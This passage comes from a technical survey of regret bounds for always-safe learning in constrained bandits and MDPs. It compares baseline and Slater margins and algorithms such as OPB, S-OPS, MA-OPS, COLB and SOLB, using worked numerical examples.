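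Their constraint limits the probability that a trajectory's total cost exceeds a budget, and their ρ is a margin in that probability. We can read this as a limit on an expected cost if we count 1 for each trajectory that exceeds the budget and 0 for every other one, so the two kinds of margin are comparable. For S states, A actions and a discount factor γ, they show that the learner needs at least a constant times

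SA · ( 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) )

samples in the worst case. Here ε is the permitted shortfall in return relative to the best policy that satisfies a slightly stricter constraint with margin ρ. The term with ε is the usual price of near-optimal performance. The term with ρ is the price of exact safety, and a larger ε does not reduce it. Lu and Yi also give an algorithm that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors, assuming that each action can lead to only a limited number of states and that a solver is available for the planning problem.

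An always-safe learner in a repeated game needs about as many observations as one that explores freely, but has to wait on the order of ρ/d rounds for each. This raises the total from the order of 1/ρ² rounds to the order of 1/(dρ). In the running example, 1/ρ² is 10,000 and 1/(dρ) is 1,000,000. If d equals ρ, exploring safely takes no longer than exploring freely, up to a constant factor.

The wait also depends on bandit feedback. If the learner in instances A and B saw the costs of all three actions after every round, it could collect evidence about the other two while playing the baseline. On the order of 1/ρ² rounds would then be enough to identify the safe action with any fixed reliability, regardless of the baseline margin.

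### Games that end before the learner finds out

Because regret can't exceed T, the theorem covers only horizons of at least 1/(dρ). We can derive a bound for shorter horizons from the same argument.

Suppose that d ≤ ρ/4 and that T is at most n, the length of the period in the proof. Replace n with T in the four steps. The relative entropy is at most 96(T − 1)dρ, which is still less than 1/8, so with probability at least 3/4 − 2δ the learner uses only strategies that are safe in both instances for the entire game. Its regret is then at least

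(1 − 2d/(ρ + 2d)) · T ≥ 2T/3.

Always playing the baseline gives regret T, and no always-safe algorithm can reliably reduce that by more than a third. In the running example, it can reduce regret by at most about 2 per cent, so the regret over 1,000 rounds is at least about 980.

For T between n and 1/(dρ), the first n rounds alone give regret of at least 1/(1152dρ), which is at least T/1152. The lower bound on regret is therefore linear in T up to 1/(dρ), although the constant becomes very small towards the end of that range.

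### The older bound of order 1/d²

Pacchiano and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that a small baseline margin adds regret that doesn't depend on the horizon. For K ≥ 4 actions and a long enough horizon, every algorithm has expected regret of at least

max( √((K − 1)T)/27, 1/(6d²) )

on some instance. In the 2024 successor, the second term is (1 − r₀)/(21d²), where r₀ is the baseline's average reward. The new factor reflects the fact that a learner loses little by playing a baseline whose reward is already close to the maximum of 1. It also repairs a scaling problem, since the 2020 instances have average rewards as high as 4 although the theorem promises values between 0 and 1.

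The construction has four relevant actions. Rewards are given here in units of u = (1 − r₀)/7, measured from the lowest reward.

| Action | Reward | Distance of average cost from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | d below |
| High-reward action | 8 | 2d above |
| Zero-reward action | 0 | d below |
| Doubtful action | 4 | 2d above in one instance, d below in the other |

When the doubtful action is unsafe, the best strategy plays the baseline with probability 2/3 and the high-reward action with probability 1/3. When the doubtful action is safe, it is a better source of slack than the baseline, so the best strategy never plays the baseline. Because the best strategies differ, a learner with low regret in both instances must play the doubtful action often enough to tell which one it faces. The action's two possible average costs differ by 3d, so this takes on the order of 1/d² plays,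 all of which are wasted if the action is unsafe.

The proof contains an error that doesn't affect the result. Both versions give the relative entropy of one observation as 2d², but for normally distributed costs with variance 1 and averages 3d apart, it is 9d²/2. Correcting this lowers the required number of plays from 1/(4d²) to 1/(9d²). But the 2020 proof also uses a loss of only 4/3 units per play, while a safe strategy loses 4 units for each play of the unsafe doubtful action. With both corrections, the regret is 4u/(9d²), which is above the stated bound of u/(3d²).

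No action in the 2024 instances has a lower cost than the baseline, so the baseline margin is also the Slater margin. As Zuo and Stradi note, the older bound is therefore the case d = ρ, where 1/d² and 1/(dρ) are equal. The learner does not have to wait in this case, because it can mix the doubtful action with the baseline and play it in a third of the rounds, even if that action is unsafe.

In 2024, Pacchiano and colleagues left open whether the quadratic dependence on the baseline margin d is optimal. It is optimal if the baseline may be the safest strategy. If ρ stays fixed while d shrinks, however, halving d only doubles the fixed cost, and Zuo and Stradi's algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. In the running example, 1/d² is 100 million and 1/(dρ) is one million.

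### Putting the two terms together

The lower bound is the sum √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), but neither pair of instances produces both terms. Since a sum of two positive numbers is at most twice the larger one, it is enough to use the pair that gives the larger bound for each horizon. Zuo and Stradi use the pair from the √T/ρ proof when d√T ≥ 1/2 and the pair with exchanged costs otherwise. In the second case, the assumption T ≥ 1/(dρ) implies d/ρ ≤ d²T < 1/4, so the requirement d ≤ ρ/4 is satisfied. The proof gives at least 1/96 of the sum with one pair and 1/1728 with the other.

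When d is well below ρ, the regret goes through three stages as the horizon grows. The table omits constants and includes the derived result for short games.

| Horizon T | Order of the lower bound | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/(dρ) | T | Up to 1 million rounds |
| From 1/(dρ) to 1/d² | 1/(dρ) | 1 million to 100 million rounds |
| Above 1/d² | √T/ρ | More than 100 million rounds |

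When d equals ρ, the middle stage disappears, and the fixed cost is at most of order √T/ρ at every horizon the theorem covers. This strengthens an example in the 2024 paper of Pacchiano and colleagues. For a margin that shrinks like T^(−3/8), their 1/d² term gives regret of order T^(3/4) if the number of actions is fixed, while the √T/ρ term gives order T^(7/8).

The boundaries in the table are only orders of magnitude. In the running example at one million rounds, the bound √T/(32ρ) is 3,125, while the fixed cost gives 868. With the constants as proved, the fixed cost is larger only if √T < 1/(36d). Combined with T ≥ 1/(dρ), this requires ρ > 1,296d. For example, if d = 0.00001 and ρ = 0.1, the fixed cost at one million rounds is still at least 868, but √T/(32ρ) is only about 313.

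## Algorithms that reach the lower bound

In the lower bound of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), the baseline's margin d affects only the second term, which does not grow with the horizon T. The always-safe algorithms of 2020 to 2025 that start from an arbitrary safe baseline have regret bounds of order √T/d or worse, so a small margin increases the part of the bound that grows with T. In 2026 Zuo and Stradi matched the lower bound with an algorithm that first finds a better baseline. All these algorithms rely on mixing the baseline with a promising strategy that may be unsafe, although in the early ones the mixing appears only in the proofs.

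### The mixing rule

The learner estimates each action's average cost, with an error bound that holds with high probability. This bound, called the confidence width, is of order 1/√N after N observations. The optimistic cost is the estimate minus the width, and the pessimistic cost is the estimate plus the width. Each round has three steps.

1. Choose a candidate strategy whose optimistic cost is at most the threshold α.
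2. Compute the candidate's pessimistic cost w.
3. If w ≤ α, play the candidate. Otherwise play the baseline with probability λ = (w − α)/(w − β) and the candidate with probability 1 − λ.

The probability 1 − λ is the exploration allowance d/(w − α + d) from before, now applied to a whole strategy instead of a single action. The mixture is safe because its expected cost is at most

λβ + (1 − λ)w = w − λ(w − β) = α.

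Suppose α = 0.5 and β = 0.45, so d = 0.05. A zero-loss action has an estimated cost of 0.62 with width 0.08, and a second action has an estimated cost of 0.40 with width 0.10, so their optimistic costs are 0.54 and 0.30. If the candidate plays the zero-loss action as often as step 1 allows, it does so with probability 5/6, because 5/6 × 0.54 + 1/6 × 0.30 = 0.5. The pessimistic costs are 0.70 and 0.50, so w = 5/6 × 0.70 + 1/6 × 0.50 = 2/3. The learner therefore plays the baseline with probability λ = (1/6)/(13/60) = 10/13 and the candidate with probability 3/13. Even if both pessimistic costs are correct, the expected cost is 10/13 × 0.45 + 3/13 × 2/3 = 0.5.

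Optimism determines which candidate strategies are permitted. Every truly safe strategy has an optimistic cost of at most α, so the comparator is always permitted, however poor the estimates are. Pessimism only determines how often the learner plays the candidate.

With several constraints, the algorithm calculates λ for each constraint the candidate might break and uses the largest. In an MDP, it randomly picks one of the two policies at the start of the episode and follows it to the end. The expected total cost is then the average of the two policies' expected total costs, weighted by λ and 1 − λ, as the proof requires.

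### Early algorithms for random rewards

The first algorithm in this line, OPB (optimistic pessimistic bandit), chooses in each round the strategy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the threshold. It does not mix explicitly. Finding this strategy is a linear program, and with one constraint it always has a solution that uses at most two actions, so Pacchiano and colleagues can solve it in closed form.

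The optimal strategy may fall outside the permitted set because its pessimistic cost may exceed α. OPB compensates by adding 1 + 2/d confidence widths to each reward estimate instead of one. This number comes from the mixing argument. Let e be the average confidence width under the optimal strategy. Its pessimistic cost is at most α + 2e, so a mixture that gives it weight η = d/(d + 2e) and the baseline the rest is in the permitted set. This mixture may earn up to 1 − η less than the optimal strategy. The additional 2/d widths raise the mixture's estimated reward by at least η × 2e/d = 2e/(d + 2e), which is exactly 1 − η. The strategy OPB selects therefore always has an optimistic reward at least as high as the optimal strategy's true reward.

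The larger bonus also makes OPB slower to abandon poor actions. Its regret bound is of order √(KT)/d, up to logarithmic factors. Pacchiano and colleagues (2024) reduce the multiplier for the linear version of the algorithm to 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/d, where r₀ is the baseline's average reward. The mixture also earns the baseline's reward, so a better baseline leaves a smaller shortfall. With d = 0.05 and r₀ = 0.9, the multiplier falls from 41 to 5.

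Pacchiano and colleagues also ran OPB on a simulated problem with four actions, lowering the threshold step by step. Regret grew as the threshold approached the baseline's cost, and the algorithm satisfied the constraint. The baseline's average cost was zero in these runs, so no other action could have a larger margin, and the experiment can't separate the effect of d from that of ρ.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, extended the approach to MDPs with unknown transitions. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, evaluates every policy with an estimated model of the environment. At first the model is so uncertain that even the baseline looks unsafe, although the learner knows it is safe. OptPess-LP therefore plays only the baseline until its pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost exceeds the true cost by less than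 d/2, where d is the margin between the true cost and the threshold. This takes on the order of 1/d² episodes when d is below 1. The algorithm then solves a linear program like OPB's, and its full regret bound over T episodes is of order √T/d + 1/d².

*DOPE* (2021), by Bura and colleagues, also begins by playing only the baseline policy. It then chooses policies using optimistic estimates of the objective and the transitions and pessimistic estimates of the constraint costs. According to Zuo and Stradi, this improved the regret bound's dependence on the number of states, and DOPE+, a 2025 refinement by Yu and colleagues, improved its dependence on the length of an episode. The leading term of both bounds is still proportional to 1/d, and DOPE+ adds a term of order 1/d². *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Li, Shu and colleagues, applies the same combination of optimism,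 pessimism and a known safe policy to problems with several objectives.

The extra 1/d² term exceeds √T/d only when T is below 1/d². At such horizons √T/d is already larger than T, so the bound is no better than the trivial one. All four algorithms therefore have the same guarantee if we track only T and d. The extra term can still matter because it is multiplied by the numbers of states and steps.

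### How S-OPS lost a factor of 1/d

These four algorithms assume that rewards come from fixed distributions. Stradi and colleagues developed S-OPS (Safe Optimistic Policy Search) for losses that an opponent chooses, and it uses the mixing rule explicitly. S-OPS updates its candidate by multiplying each action's weight by exp(−η × estimated loss), where η is a learning rate. It then moves to the closest strategy, measured by relative entropy, whose optimistic cost is within the threshold. Because the learner sees only the loss of the action it plays, the estimate divides that loss by roughly the probability of playing the action, which gives more weight to the observed losses of rarely played actions.

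The original regret bound was of order √T/d² for margins d below 1. Zuo and Stradi prove a bound of order √T/d for essentially the same algorithm by analysing more carefully how it uses the baseline. The argument is easiest to follow with one decision per round and one constraint.

A round in which the learner plays the baseline with probability λ adds at most λ to the regret from baseline play, so the task is to bound Σλ. Let e now stand for the candidate's apparent excess w − α, when this is positive. Rearranging the mixing rule gives

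λd = (1 − λ)e, and therefore Σλ = (1/d) Σ(1 − λ)e.

The candidate's optimistic cost is at most α, so e is at most twice the average confidence width under the candidate. The learner plays the candidate with probability 1 − λ, so (1 − λ)e is at most twice the expected confidence width of the action it is about to observe. Each observation narrows the width of the observed action, and the widths of all observed actions sum to order √(KT) over the run. So Σλ is of order √(KT)/d.

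Stradi and colleagues had instead bounded the sum of the errors without the weights 1 − λ. A candidate with a large error may be played with probability only about d, so the error can persist for many rounds before the learner has enough data to reduce it. Allowing for this delay added the second factor of 1/d to their bound. But the learner mostly plays the baseline in those rounds, and the first factor already accounts for that. In the worked round above, e/d is about 3.3, which is too large to be a useful bound on a probability because it exceeds 1. Including the weight gives (1 − λ)e/d = 10/13, which is exactly the probability of playing the baseline.

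Learning the losses also adds a term of order √T/d to the regret. The learner may play the candidate with a probability as low as d, so its loss estimates can be up to 1/d times noisier than if it always played the candidate.

The remaining factor of 1/d reflects how S-OPS behaves on at least some problems. In the harmless instance behind the √T/ρ bound, the candidate soon consists almost entirely of the zero-loss action, and S-OPS guards against its uncertain cost by mixing in only the baseline. With the error bound of 0.073 from that example and d = 0.05, it has to play the baseline with probability 0.59, whereas mixing in the low-cost action instead would require a probability of only 0.42. Since S-OPS never replaces its baseline, the small margin adds to its regret in every round.

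### Searching for a better baseline

Zuo and Stradi match the lower bound with an algorithm called MA-OPS (Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search). It first searches for a strategy with a large margin, regardless of its losses, and then runs S-OPS with that strategy as the new baseline. Stradi and colleagues' CV-OPS follows a similar plan and starts without a baseline, but unlike CV-OPS, MA-OPS stays safe throughout.

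The search repeats the following steps.

1. Find the strategy with the lowest optimistic cost. Its optimistic margin, which we call the upper estimate, is at least ρ with high probability.
2. If 2d is at least the upper estimate, end the search and keep the original baseline.
3. Calculate the same strategy's pessimistic margin, α − w, which we call the lower estimate. If twice the lower estimate is at least the upper estimate, end the search and adopt the strategy as the new baseline, with w as the bound on its cost.
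4. Otherwise, mix the strategy with the original baseline by the mixing rule until the learner has played it once. Update the cost estimates and return to step 1.

Either way of stopping gives a baseline whose known margin is at least half the upper estimate, and so at least ρ/2. The algorithm does not need ρ as an input. The upper estimate must be at least ρ because a lower one could end the search at a baseline whose margin is less than ρ/2.

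For example, let α = 0.5 and d = 0.01, and suppose the lowest-cost action has an average cost of 0.40, so ρ = 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that its estimated cost is exactly 0.40 at every stage and that step 1 always selects it as the strategy.

| Confidence width | Upper estimate of the margin | Lower estimate of the margin | Probability of playing the action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
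| 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 1/21 | Continue |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 1/6 | Continue |
| 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1 | Continue |
| 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.07 | – | Adopt the action |

In the third row, the learner already knows that the action is safe and plays it in every round. The search continues because a margin of 0.04 might still be much smaller than the best available. The search ends with a known margin of 0.07, seven times the original baseline's margin.

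Even if the original baseline is already the safest strategy, the learner has to collect enough data to rule out a margin above 2d before it can move on to S-OPS.

### Why the search takes about 1/(dρ) rounds

The search takes on the order of 1/(dρ) rounds. It needs on the order of 1/ρ² observations, and the learner plays the doubtful strategy with probability at least d. If that probability stayed at d, the search would take on the order of 1/(dρ²) rounds, but the waits between observations shorten as the estimates improve, which reduces the total by a factor of 1/ρ.

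Zuo and Stradi derive the number of observations and the waiting time from the gap between the upper and lower estimates. With one decision per round, this gap is at most twice the average confidence width of the strategy being tested. The gaps over N observations therefore sum to at most C√N, where C depends on the number of actions and a logarithm.

While the search continues, the lower estimate is less than half the upper one, so each gap is more than ρ/2 and the N gaps sum to more than Nρ/2. This sum is also at most C√N, so Nρ/2 < C√N. Therefore N is below 4C²/ρ², and the sum of the gaps is at most of order 1/ρ.

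The learner plays the baseline an average of λ/(1 − λ) times before each observation. By the mixing rule, this average wait equals (w − α)/d, or zero if w is at most α. In the table, it is 20 rounds when the width is 0.30 and 5 rounds when the width is 0.15. Because the upper estimate is not negative, w − α never exceeds the gap. The total wait is therefore at most of order (1/d) × (1/ρ) = 1/(dρ).

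The observations take another 1/ρ² rounds, which is at most 1/(dρ) because d ≤ ρ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1 the first estimate is 10,000 rounds and the refined estimate is 1,000.

MA-OPS does not use losses during the search, so its regret may be as high as 1 per round, which produces the 1/(dρ) term. S-OPS then starts from a margin of at least ρ/2 and adds regret of order √T/ρ. Under the existing S-OPS bound, a search that found a margin closer to ρ could improve this second term by at most a factor of two.

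### The upper bounds compared

The table shows only the dependence on T, d and ρ, for margins below 1. The last column uses T = 1,000,000, d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1 and omits constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Losses or rewards | Order of the regret bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPB | Random | √T/d | 100,000 |
| OptPess-LP | Random | √T/d + 1/d² | 110,000 |
| DOPE | Random | √T/d (leading term) | 100,000 |
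| DOPE+ | Random | √T/d + 1/d² | 110,000 |
| S-OPS, 2025 analysis | Chosen by an opponent | √T/d² | 10,000,000 |
| S-OPS, 2026 analysis | Chosen by an opponent | √T/d | 100,000 |
| MA-OPS | Chosen by an opponent | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 11,000 |

The figure for MA-OPS is the sum of 10,000 from √T/ρ and 1,000 from the search. The 2025 bound for S-OPS is uninformative in this example because regret can't exceed one million. If d were 0.001, √T/d would also reach one million, while the figure for MA-OPS would rise only to 20,000.

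MA-OPS's guarantee also becomes useful earlier. √T/d is below T only after 1/d² = 10,000 rounds, whereas √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) is below T after about 1,400. If d is at least ρ/2, however, MA-OPS improves little on S-OPS.

These figures are guarantees, and an algorithm may do better. This is particularly true of OPB, because its linear program can use any action as a source of slack once the data show that the action is well within the safety limit. S-OPS has less room to improve because it is tied to the original baseline.

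### What the match covers

The upper and lower bounds agree in their dependence on T, d and ρ, up to logarithmic factors. They have not been shown to agree in anything else. The lower bound uses three actions, one constraint and one decision per round. For |X| states, |A| actions and episodes of L steps, the upper bound is of order

L²|X|√(|A|T)/ρ + L²|X|³|A|/(dρ).

The number of constraints appears only inside logarithms. The lower bound can't show whether the factors L² and |X|³ are necessary, because L and |X| do not vary across its instances.

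For long episodes, these factors can outweigh the better margin. Zuo and Stradi restate their bound for S states that recur at every step, so that |X| is about LS, and compare it with DOPE+'s bound under one constraint. The leading terms are L³S√(|A|T)/ρ for MA-OPS and L^(5/2)S√(|A|T)/d for DOPE+, so MA-OPS has the smaller one only if ρ/d exceeds √L. With 100 steps per episode, ρ would have to be more than ten times d. However, DOPE+ solves an easier problem, since its rewards are random.

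The omitted constants and logarithms are also large. In the search example, the learner can stop once the action's confidence width falls to a third of ρ, or about 0.033. With three actions, δ = 0.05 and the widths that Zuo and Stradi define, this takes about 150,000 observations of that action, even if its estimated cost is exactly right. The simplified count of 1/ρ² gives only 100. A game of one million rounds is long enough for this search, but the search would take up a substantial part of it.

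MA-OPS and the matching lower bound come from the same 2026 preprint, so the claim of optimality is recent. When each round has a single decision, a reader can check the main steps by hand: the mixing rule, the weighted sum of errors and the count of search rounds. The general result for MDPs needs much longer proofs, which must control errors in the estimated transitions as well as in the costs.

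## Whether the dependence on the margin can be avoided

The lower bound √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) applies to a learner that never breaks the constraint, starts from a known baseline and has to learn the costs from noisy observations. Its proof also relies on losses that make the baseline a poor choice and, for the first term, on an optimal action whose cost lies exactly on the threshold. Changing one of these premises can reduce or remove the effect of the margins.

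### Knowing the margins

Telling the learner d and ρ does not help. The two instances in each pair share both margins, so the learner cannot use them to tell which instance it faces, and the proofs hold without change. MA-OPS also matches the bound, up to logarithmic factors, without taking ρ as an input.

Knowing which strategy has the margin ρ would help the learner. In instances A and B, this would identify the safe zero-loss action, so the learner would not have to search for it. More generally, the learner could use that strategy as its baseline. Then d would equal ρ, and the fixed regret term would be at most of order √T/ρ at the horizons the theorem covers. The √T/ρ term would remain, because its proof holds even if the learner knows the low-cost action from the start.

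### Allowing some violation

COLB, an algorithm by Genalti and colleagues for soft constraints, has a regret bound that does not depend on the margin, and it does not require a strictly safe strategy to exist. In each round it chooses from the set of strategies whose optimistic cost is at most the threshold plus a technical allowance of K/T, and it plays the chosen strategy without mixing in a baseline. As in step 1 of the mixing rule, this set contains the comparator or a strategy very close to it with high probability, so uncertainty about the costs does not force COLB away from a good strategy. If ω is the comparator's average loss per round, the regret is of order √(KωT) up to logarithmic factors, as in a bandit problem without constraints.

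In return, COLB's strategies may exceed the threshold by up to about twice their average confidence width. The total excess is of order √(KT ln(TKm/δ)), where m is the number of constraints. With three actions, one constraint, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 630, or 0.06 per round, ignoring the constant factor. SV-OPS, by Stradi and colleagues, gives the same kind of guarantee for MDPs, with regret and violation both of order √T.

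Regret below the lower bound also requires a total violation of order √T, and avoiding violation adds more regret as the margin shrinks. In the earlier example with T = 10,000, each unit of violation avoided adds 4.9 units of regret for ρ = 0.1 and 44 for ρ = 0.01.

The constant in front of √T matters too. In that example, a learner that takes no precaution has a violation of 12.5, or √T/8, in the dangerous instance. An algorithm that keeps its violation below half that amount must still take at least half of the precaution, so its regret remains of order √T/ρ.

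### How the results count violation

Some papers measure violation in a way that lets safe rounds offset unsafe ones. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) distinguish strong violation, the measure used so far, from weak violation, which also subtracts the slack of safe rounds. An algorithm that alternates between 0.1 above the threshold and 0.1 below it has zero weak violation, even though every second round is unsafe. Many practical algorithms penalize violation, raising the penalty after unsafe rounds and lowering it after safe ones. Müller and colleagues explain that such algorithms can oscillate in this way.

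Counting violation weakly, so that safe rounds can offset unsafe ones, does not by itself remove the dependence on the margin. The earlier calculation of how cautious a learner with some violation must be still holds, so the √T/ρ bound also applies to learners whose weak violation grows more slowly than √T.

This is consistent with a result in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026). For random constraints, their algorithm has expected regret of order √T and expected weak violation of order √T log T, even if no strategy is strictly safe. A 2017 algorithm by other researchers had a violation bound of order √T/ρ, so the margin ρ appeared in the violation bound instead of the regret bound. The 2017 analysis needs the slack of a strictly safe strategy to keep the penalty weight on violations from growing too large. The new algorithm instead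 subtracts a correction from this weight in every round. The corrections add to the violation bound, but only up to order √T log T.

The lower bound doesn't apply in this model, and the margin disappears, because the learner's violation may grow slightly faster than √T. The learner also sees the full loss and constraint functions after each move, but this doesn't explain the difference, since the √T/ρ term remains even if the learner observes every action's cost.

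Yu and colleagues also bound strong violation by order √T log T for constraints that may change arbitrarily, but the comparator must satisfy each round's actual constraint. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an action costs 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Its average cost is safe, but it breaks the constraint in about 40 per cent of rounds, so the comparator can't play it in those rounds. This restriction on the comparator makes low regret easier to achieve.

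*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) proves a much smaller bound on strong violation, constant up to logarithms. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, learns in an MDP with random rewards and starts without a known safe policy. In episode t, it tightens the threshold by a buffer of order t^(−1/6). These buffers sum to order T^(5/6) over T episodes, and the regret is of the same order.

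The Slater margin still matters. FlexDOME needs its value as an input, and tightening the threshold by ε can reduce reward in proportion to ε/ρ, for the same reason as in the √T/ρ bound. For a fixed margin, T^(5/6) grows faster than √T/ρ and exceeds it once T is above roughly 1/ρ³, ignoring constants.

Even the "near-constant" violation can be large. The analysis assumes the maximum violation in every episode until the buffer falls below ρ/2, which takes on the order of 1/ρ⁶ episodes. For ρ = 0.1, that is on the order of a million episodes, ignoring constants. Zuo and colleagues report almost no violation in experiments with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode. But they multiplied the buffer by 10⁻⁵ to make the algorithm less cautious, so these results are little evidence of how the schedule in the theorem would perform.

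FlexDOME has an advantage that these rates do not show. Its regret counts only the episodes in which it earns less than the optimum. With suitable parameters, its current policy also becomes safe and nearly optimal, whereas many algorithms guarantee this only for an average of their policies.

### Starting without a safe strategy

CV-OPS, an algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, drops the safety requirement only while it searches for a baseline. It needs a strictly safe policy to exist but is not given one. With a single constraint, it works as follows.

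1. Run an ordinary regret-minimising algorithm on the costs and ignore the losses.
2. Stop when the total observed slack exceeds a bound that allows for learning errors and noise. After t episodes, this bound is of order √(t ln t).
3. Use a random choice among the policies played so far as the baseline. With high probability, its margin is at least ρ/2.
4. Run S-OPS from this baseline for the remaining episodes.

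With several constraints, a second algorithm puts weight on whichever constraint the policies violate most, and the first algorithm minimises the weighted costs.

Because the algorithm in step 1 has low regret on the costs, the total slack after t episodes is at least ρt − C√(t ln t) for some constant C. The search therefore ends once ρt exceeds a fixed multiple of √(t ln t). This gives a search length of order 1/ρ², up to logarithmic factors, or the order 1/ρ⁴ bound that Stradi and colleagues prove if ln t is replaced with the larger √t.

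The total violation is at most proportional to the length of the search. The 2026 analysis of S-OPS then gives a regret bound of √T/ρ + 1/ρ⁴. The margin d no longer appears because there is no initial baseline, but the √T term still has a factor of 1/ρ. This factor is unavoidable for any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than √T.

In the example with d = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.01, the fixed term for MA-OPS is about one million, ignoring constants. If the learner accepted unsafe episodes early on, a search of order 1/ρ² would take 10,000 episodes, a reduction by a factor of 100. But the proved bound of 1/ρ⁴ is 100 million, so the existing theorem does not establish this reduction.

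Instances A and B also give a lower bound on the violation without a baseline. Without it, the two remaining actions have average costs 1/2 − ρ and 1/2 + 2ρ, with the order swapped between the instances. For any strategy, the signed excesses in the two instances add up to ρ. By the earlier estimate, one observation contributes at most 48ρ² to the relative entropy, so the learner can't reliably tell the instances apart in the first 1/(384ρ²) rounds. In at least one instance, its strong violation is then at least 1/(768ρ) with probability at least 3/8. Some violation of order at least 1/ρ is therefore unavoidable, which leaves a large gap to the upper bound of order 1/ρ⁴.

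### Knowing the costs before each move

Hard safety does not require a margin if the learner can compute the safe set before it moves. With one decision per round and known average costs, the optimistic set that SV-OPS uses would equal the safe set. SV-OPS would then achieve its regret bound of order √T without any violation.

The same is possible when the constraint changes over time, provided the learner sees each change early enough. Zhang and Mo (2026), in *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning*, study a controller that divides a wireless link among several sensors. A sensor's age of information measures how old the controller's latest data from it are, and this age must stay within a deadline in every time slot. If a sensor has age A and the chosen allocation refreshes it to a degree r between 0 and 1, its next age is

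1 + (1 − r)A.

To meet a deadline D, the controller needs a degree r of at least (A + 1 − D)/A, which is 1/4 when A = 4 and D = 4. Since r is a linear function of the allocation and the controller measures the coefficients at the start of the slot, it knows exactly which allocations are safe.

In each round, the algorithm moves its proposed allocation to the nearest safe one, plays that allocation and uses the observed slope of the loss to form the next proposal. Its regret is at most (3/2)RG√T, where R is the diameter of the set of allocations (at most √2) and G is the largest slope. Zhang and Mo also prove a lower bound of order √T. Neither bound contains a margin, and the algorithm never misses a deadline in the model. In simulations with four sensors, it met every deadline in ten runs, while four other methods missed deadlines in 1.65 to 64 per cent of slots.

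The guarantee requires a safe allocation to exist in every slot, which depends partly on the algorithm's own earlier choices because they determine the current ages. The regret bound compares the algorithm with a single fixed allocation that is safe in every slot. The model also treats refreshes as fractions or averages, whereas a real packet either arrives or doesn't. To protect against errors in carrying out an allocation, Zhang and Mo tighten the constraint in proportion to the size of the error, so a precaution is needed again whenever the controller is uncertain about the effects of its choice.

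### A baseline close to the optimum

A precaution increases regret only if the safer strategy has a higher loss. In the √T/ρ proof, the baseline and the low-cost action lose 1/2 more per round than the zero-loss action. If they lost only 0.01 more, the learner would still need a total precaution of 123 for T = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, but its regret would be 1.2 instead of 62.

Genalti and colleagues prove a lower bound that includes this effect. Let x° be the baseline and x* the comparator, and define

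κ² = (1/T) Σₜ (ℓₜ·(x° − x*))² and ω = (1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ·x*.

κ is the root-mean-square difference between their losses, and ω is again the comparator's average loss. (The paper's formal definition leaves out the division by T for ω, but its bounds require it.) For given limits on κ and ω, every always-safe algorithm has expected regret of at least order

κ√T/ρ + √(ωT)

on some sequence of losses within those limits. The theorem allows ω up to 1/2 and requires it to be at least about (ln T)/T. As in the rest of the paper's main analysis, d equals ρ.

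Only the first term contains the margin. The second reflects the usual difficulty of a bandit problem. Ignoring constants, for T = 1,000,000, ρ = 0.1 and ω = 0.25, the first term is 5,000 if κ = 0.5 and 100 if κ = 0.01, while the second is 500 in both cases. Safety is the larger source of regret only if κ exceeds ρ√ω, which is 0.05 here.

The squares in κ prevent positive and negative differences from cancelling. If the baseline loses 1 more than the comparator in half the rounds and 1 less in the other half, the two have the same total loss, but κ is 1. An opponent who reacts to the learner can make the baseline bad in the rounds when the learner relies on it most.

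SOLB, the authors' algorithm for hard constraints, mixes COLB's candidate with the baseline by the mixing rule. Its regret bound is of order

Kκ√T/ρ + √(KωT)/ρ,

up to logarithms. The first term comes from playing the baseline. As a rough guide, the learner plays it with probability of order 1/(ρ√t) in round t, so the squares of these probabilities sum to about (ln T)/ρ². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (which bounds a sum of products by the sums of squares) then limits the regret from baseline play to order κ√T/ρ, apart from a logarithm and the factor K.

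SOLB's upper bound matches the lower bound in κ, ω and T, but its second term has an extra factor of 1/ρ. Genalti and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can avoid this factor, but conjecture that one can, because learning the losses should be no harder with a constraint than without one. The factor arises because SOLB, like S-OPS, may have to estimate losses from a candidate that it rarely plays. This gives the conjecture some support, since SOLB plays the candidate more often as the cost estimates improve.

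A different learning rate would remove part of the factor 1/ρ. The paper's intermediate bound on the candidate's regret contains the terms K/η and ηωT/ρ, where η is the learning rate. The paper sets η to about √(K/(ωT)), which makes the second term √(KωT)/ρ. With η = √(Kρ/(ωT)), both terms equal √(KωT/ρ). For ρ = 0.01, this change reduces the extra factor from 100 to 10. The upper limit on η also adds a term of order K/ρ, which does not grow with the horizon.

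SOLB's guarantee also takes many rounds to become useful. Another intermediate bound includes a term of order K/ρ⁶, which the final theorem omits. This term depends on T only through a logarithm, but for K = 3 and ρ = 0.1 it is about three million.

A baseline with low loss also reduces the fixed regret term 1/(dρ). The baseline has loss 1 in instances A and B. If its loss were κ instead, the lower bound for that pair would become κ/(1152dρ). With one decision per round, the search in MA-OPS would then add at most about κ/(dρ) + 1/ρ² to the regret. The 1/ρ² term comes from testing strategies whose losses may be high.

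### An optimum strictly inside the constraint

The argument for the √T/ρ term fails for long horizons if the optimal action has a positive safety gap Δ. Suppose the zero-loss action has an average cost of 1/2 − Δ. After t rounds, a cautious learner needs a precaution of about (1/√t − Δ)/ρ, and it needs none once t exceeds 1/Δ². The total precaution over all rounds is therefore of order 1/(Δρ), which does not grow with T.

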